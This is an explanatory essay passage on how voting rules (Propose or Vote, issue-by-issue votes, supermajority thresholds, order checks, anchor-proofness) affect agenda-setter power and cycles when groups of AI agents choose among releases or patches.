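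When delay is harmful, allowing amendments can leave every member worse off, on average, than forbidding them. Britz and Gersbach find that smaller groups lose less time and divide the prize more equally, so they suggest letting a small representative committee amend a proposal before the whole group votes yes or no. In a laboratory test of the two rules, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) also found longer delays and more equal divisions with amendments, though proposers got more than their partners under both rules. A later analysis co-written by Morton pooled all the majority-rule experiments on Baron and Ferejohn's model through 2018 and found results broadly in line with the theory.

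*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes a different procedure, in which each member first chooses whether to propose or to vote and can't do both. If only one member proposes, that proposal passes automatically. If several do, two of their proposals are chosen at random, and the members who chose to vote decide between them. If nobody proposes, the group adopts a randomly chosen member's favourite.

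Suppose three reviewers want to give a new release to 10%, 30% and 60% of users on the first day. In equilibrium, the reviewer who wants 30% proposes it, and the other two keep their votes by not proposing. If the reviewer who wants 60% also made a proposal, only the reviewer who wants 10% could vote, and it would reject anything above 30%. The Condorcet winner, 30%, therefore passes without an agenda setter, in at most one vote.

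In the model, the options lie on one line, members dislike equal distances in either direction equally, and everyone knows how the group's favourites are distributed. An even number of members can still produce a bad result. If four members' favourites are −4, −3, 3 and 4, the two at the ends may make the proposals while the two in the middle vote. The vote ties, and a coin toss picks −4 or 4, although a point in the middle would be a better compromise. Gersbach solves this by adding an artificial voter when the number of members is even and putting every proposal through a series of votes, which leaves only the median outcome.

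This could help a group of agents whose orchestrator would otherwise leave out the Condorcet winner. It offers no such guarantee for the cycle over A, B and C, which has no Condorcet winner.

### Voting on one issue at a time

A group deciding several issues can prevent some cycles by voting on each issue separately instead of on packages. Suppose three reviewers must choose the hours of testing and the percentage of users who get the release on the first day. Each prefers the combination nearer to its favourite, with one hour and one percentage point counted as equal distances.

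| Reviewer | Favourite testing time | Favourite share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 hours | 50% |
| Cost | 20 hours | 10% |
| Safety | 60 hours | 30% |

If they vote on each issue separately, they settle on the medians, 20 hours and 30%. Nobody can win a vote to change only one of the two. But the cost and safety reviewers both prefer a package of 30 hours and 15%, which would win by two votes to one if the rules allowed it.

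The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called this kind of result a structure-induced equilibrium in 1979. The outcome is stable because the rules keep some proposals off the agenda, even though a majority would support them. Legislatures do something similar when they give each committee its own subject and require amendments to stay within that subject.

William Riker objected that people who lose under a set of rules will try to change the rules. In this example, the cost and safety reviewers have a majority for the package, so they also have a majority for allowing packages. The conflict over the release becomes a conflict over procedure, which may be just as unstable.

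The objection is strong when the same majority can change the rules at any time, but weaker when the rules govern many future decisions, because today's majority can't be sure a change will benefit it later. AI agents usually can't rewrite the program that runs them, so conflict over the rules would more likely arise between the people who configure it. This conflict could also use up resources. In the model in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024), members spend effort to improve their chances of making the next proposal, but this effort doesn't enlarge the prize they then divide.

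Separate votes also work poorly when a member's choice on one issue depends on the outcome of another, as it could in the flying club. For example, a reviewer might accept a large share of users only after long testing. Whoever divides the question then gains a different kind of agenda control.

### Requiring more votes

The nine agents could break their cycle by requiring more than five votes to replace the current release.

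| Votes needed | Releases that no rival can replace |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 6 | A |
| 7 | A and C |
| 8 or 9 | A, B and C |

If replacing the default takes six votes, C can no longer replace A, so the group can settle on A. A setter who wanted C could still keep it as the default by never proposing B, because A can't replace C directly. If it takes seven votes, C remains the default even if everyone can make proposals. If it takes eight or nine, no default can be replaced, not even B, although seven of the nine agents prefer A to B.

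The six-vote rule works for these rankings but can allow cycles under others. By the Nakamura number, a group of nine needs a seven-vote rule to rule out cycles among three options whatever the rankings. A developer who wants that guarantee therefore has to accept that the starting point will sometimes decide the outcome.

Higher thresholds also make a proposer share more. In Baron and Ferejohn's model with five patient members, the proposer must give each partner one-fifth of the prize to win its vote. The proposer keeps 60% if it needs three votes including its own, 40% if it needs four and 20% if it needs all five. Kim (2017) studied a version in which a member whose proposal fails can't propose again. In that version, under unanimity, the first proposer in a patient group keeps less than the others, who can still propose.

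In these models, the proposer works out what the others will accept. Fuad Ali's language-model proposers mostly failed to do this under unanimity. A developer could reduce the damage by choosing an acceptable default, or by telling proposers how many agents would gain from each plan. Higher thresholds are most attractive when a bad change would do serious harm and keeping things as they are would not. They make less sense when agents must choose a plan before any work can start.

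When the group is dividing a resource, a higher threshold only slows an adaptive setter down, unless it gives somebody a veto.

### Trying other orders

A group can keep its usual procedure but check whether another order would have changed the result. If the agents have submitted full rankings, a program can check this without querying them again. With sincere votes on one pair at a time, an option can win under some order if a chain of majority wins leads from it to every other option. In the nine-agent example, all three releases meet this condition. The orchestrator could then report that C won under the order it used, and that A and B would each have won under a different order.

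The check is harder when the order affects a discussion. The orchestrator has to run the discussion again, with the agents speaking or seeing the options in a different order. Language models' answers can also vary by chance, so the orchestrator must repeat the original order several times as well. If C wins seven of ten runs under one order and five of ten under another, the difference could easily be noise.

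Rerunning the vote in different orders takes computing time and doesn't settle what to do when the winner changes. A person who decides after seeing all the results has the power that the orchestrator had before. Reporting the results is still useful because the final vote count alone wouldn't show that the group's choice depended on procedure. For the test to be informative, someone other than the setter should choose the orders, since a setter could report only those that gave the same winner.

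### Does it help if manipulation is hard to compute?

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that how hard it is for a setter to work out which options or voters to add or remove depends on the voting rule. When the option with the most first choices wins, finding the right options to add is computationally hard in general, but finding the right voters to add is easy. When only a Condorcet winner can win, adding options can never turn a loser into the winner, and finding the right voters to add is hard.

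"Hard" here means that no known method stays fast in every case as the numbers grow, so the problem may still be easy for small groups. With twenty patches there are only about a million possible lists, and a computer could check them all quickly if it had the agents' rankings. The order of pairwise votes offers even less protection, because a program can follow chains of majority wins without trying every order.

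The difficulty of computing a manipulation could matter more in a system with thousands of options or voters, but a setter may find a good manipulation without solving the hardest cases. The same difficulty affects an honest auditor who wants to know whether another list would have changed the result. Hiding the agents' rankings from the setter until the agenda is fixed would protect the group more directly.

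### When the order changes the ballots

Full rankings and fixed rules assume that the agents' preferences don't depend on how the options are presented. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) drop that assumption in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*. In their model, voters see options one at a time and approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. A good option seen early becomes an anchor that makes later ones look worse.

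Suppose five voters find both a and b acceptable, but two prefer a and three prefer b. If each voter sees its favourite first, it approves only that option, and b wins three approvals to two. If everyone sees a first, the two who prefer a approve only a, while the other three approve both. Option a then wins five approvals to three, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if changing the order in which voters see the options never changes the result. They prove that an approval-based rule has this property only if it returns the same result whatever the votes. Any other rule can fail with just one voter biased by the order, because there are cases in which that voter's ballot decides the result.

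Some groups are safe from the agenda setter, even though no useful rule protects every group. Under ordinary approval voting, the order can't displace a sole leader if more voters rank it first than find any one rival acceptable. This is likely when most voters accept only their favourite, but unlikely when nearly everyone finds several options good enough, as may be true of a list of working patches.

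The setter's power also depends on what it knows about the voters. If a rule meets two basic conditions about unanimous approval, a setter who knows nothing about the voters has no order that is always at least as good for it as every other. Knowing only how many voters accept each option, or how many rank it first, can be enough for such an order to exist. An orchestrator that reads the agents' messages would often know more than these counts.

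Showing the options in random order removes any consistent advantage, but the order drawn can still decide a particular vote. The model describes one bias, and language models may respond to order in other ways, such as the position bias that Xu and colleagues found. Before trusting a set of rankings, a developer can test for order effects by giving the same evaluator the same options in several orders.

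With AI evaluators, an orchestrator can also show each option to a fresh copy of the evaluator that has seen none of the others, so no earlier option acts as an anchor. This is hard to do with people. Each copy must grade its option instead of comparing it with others, so the quality of the result depends on how well the copies agree on what each grade means.
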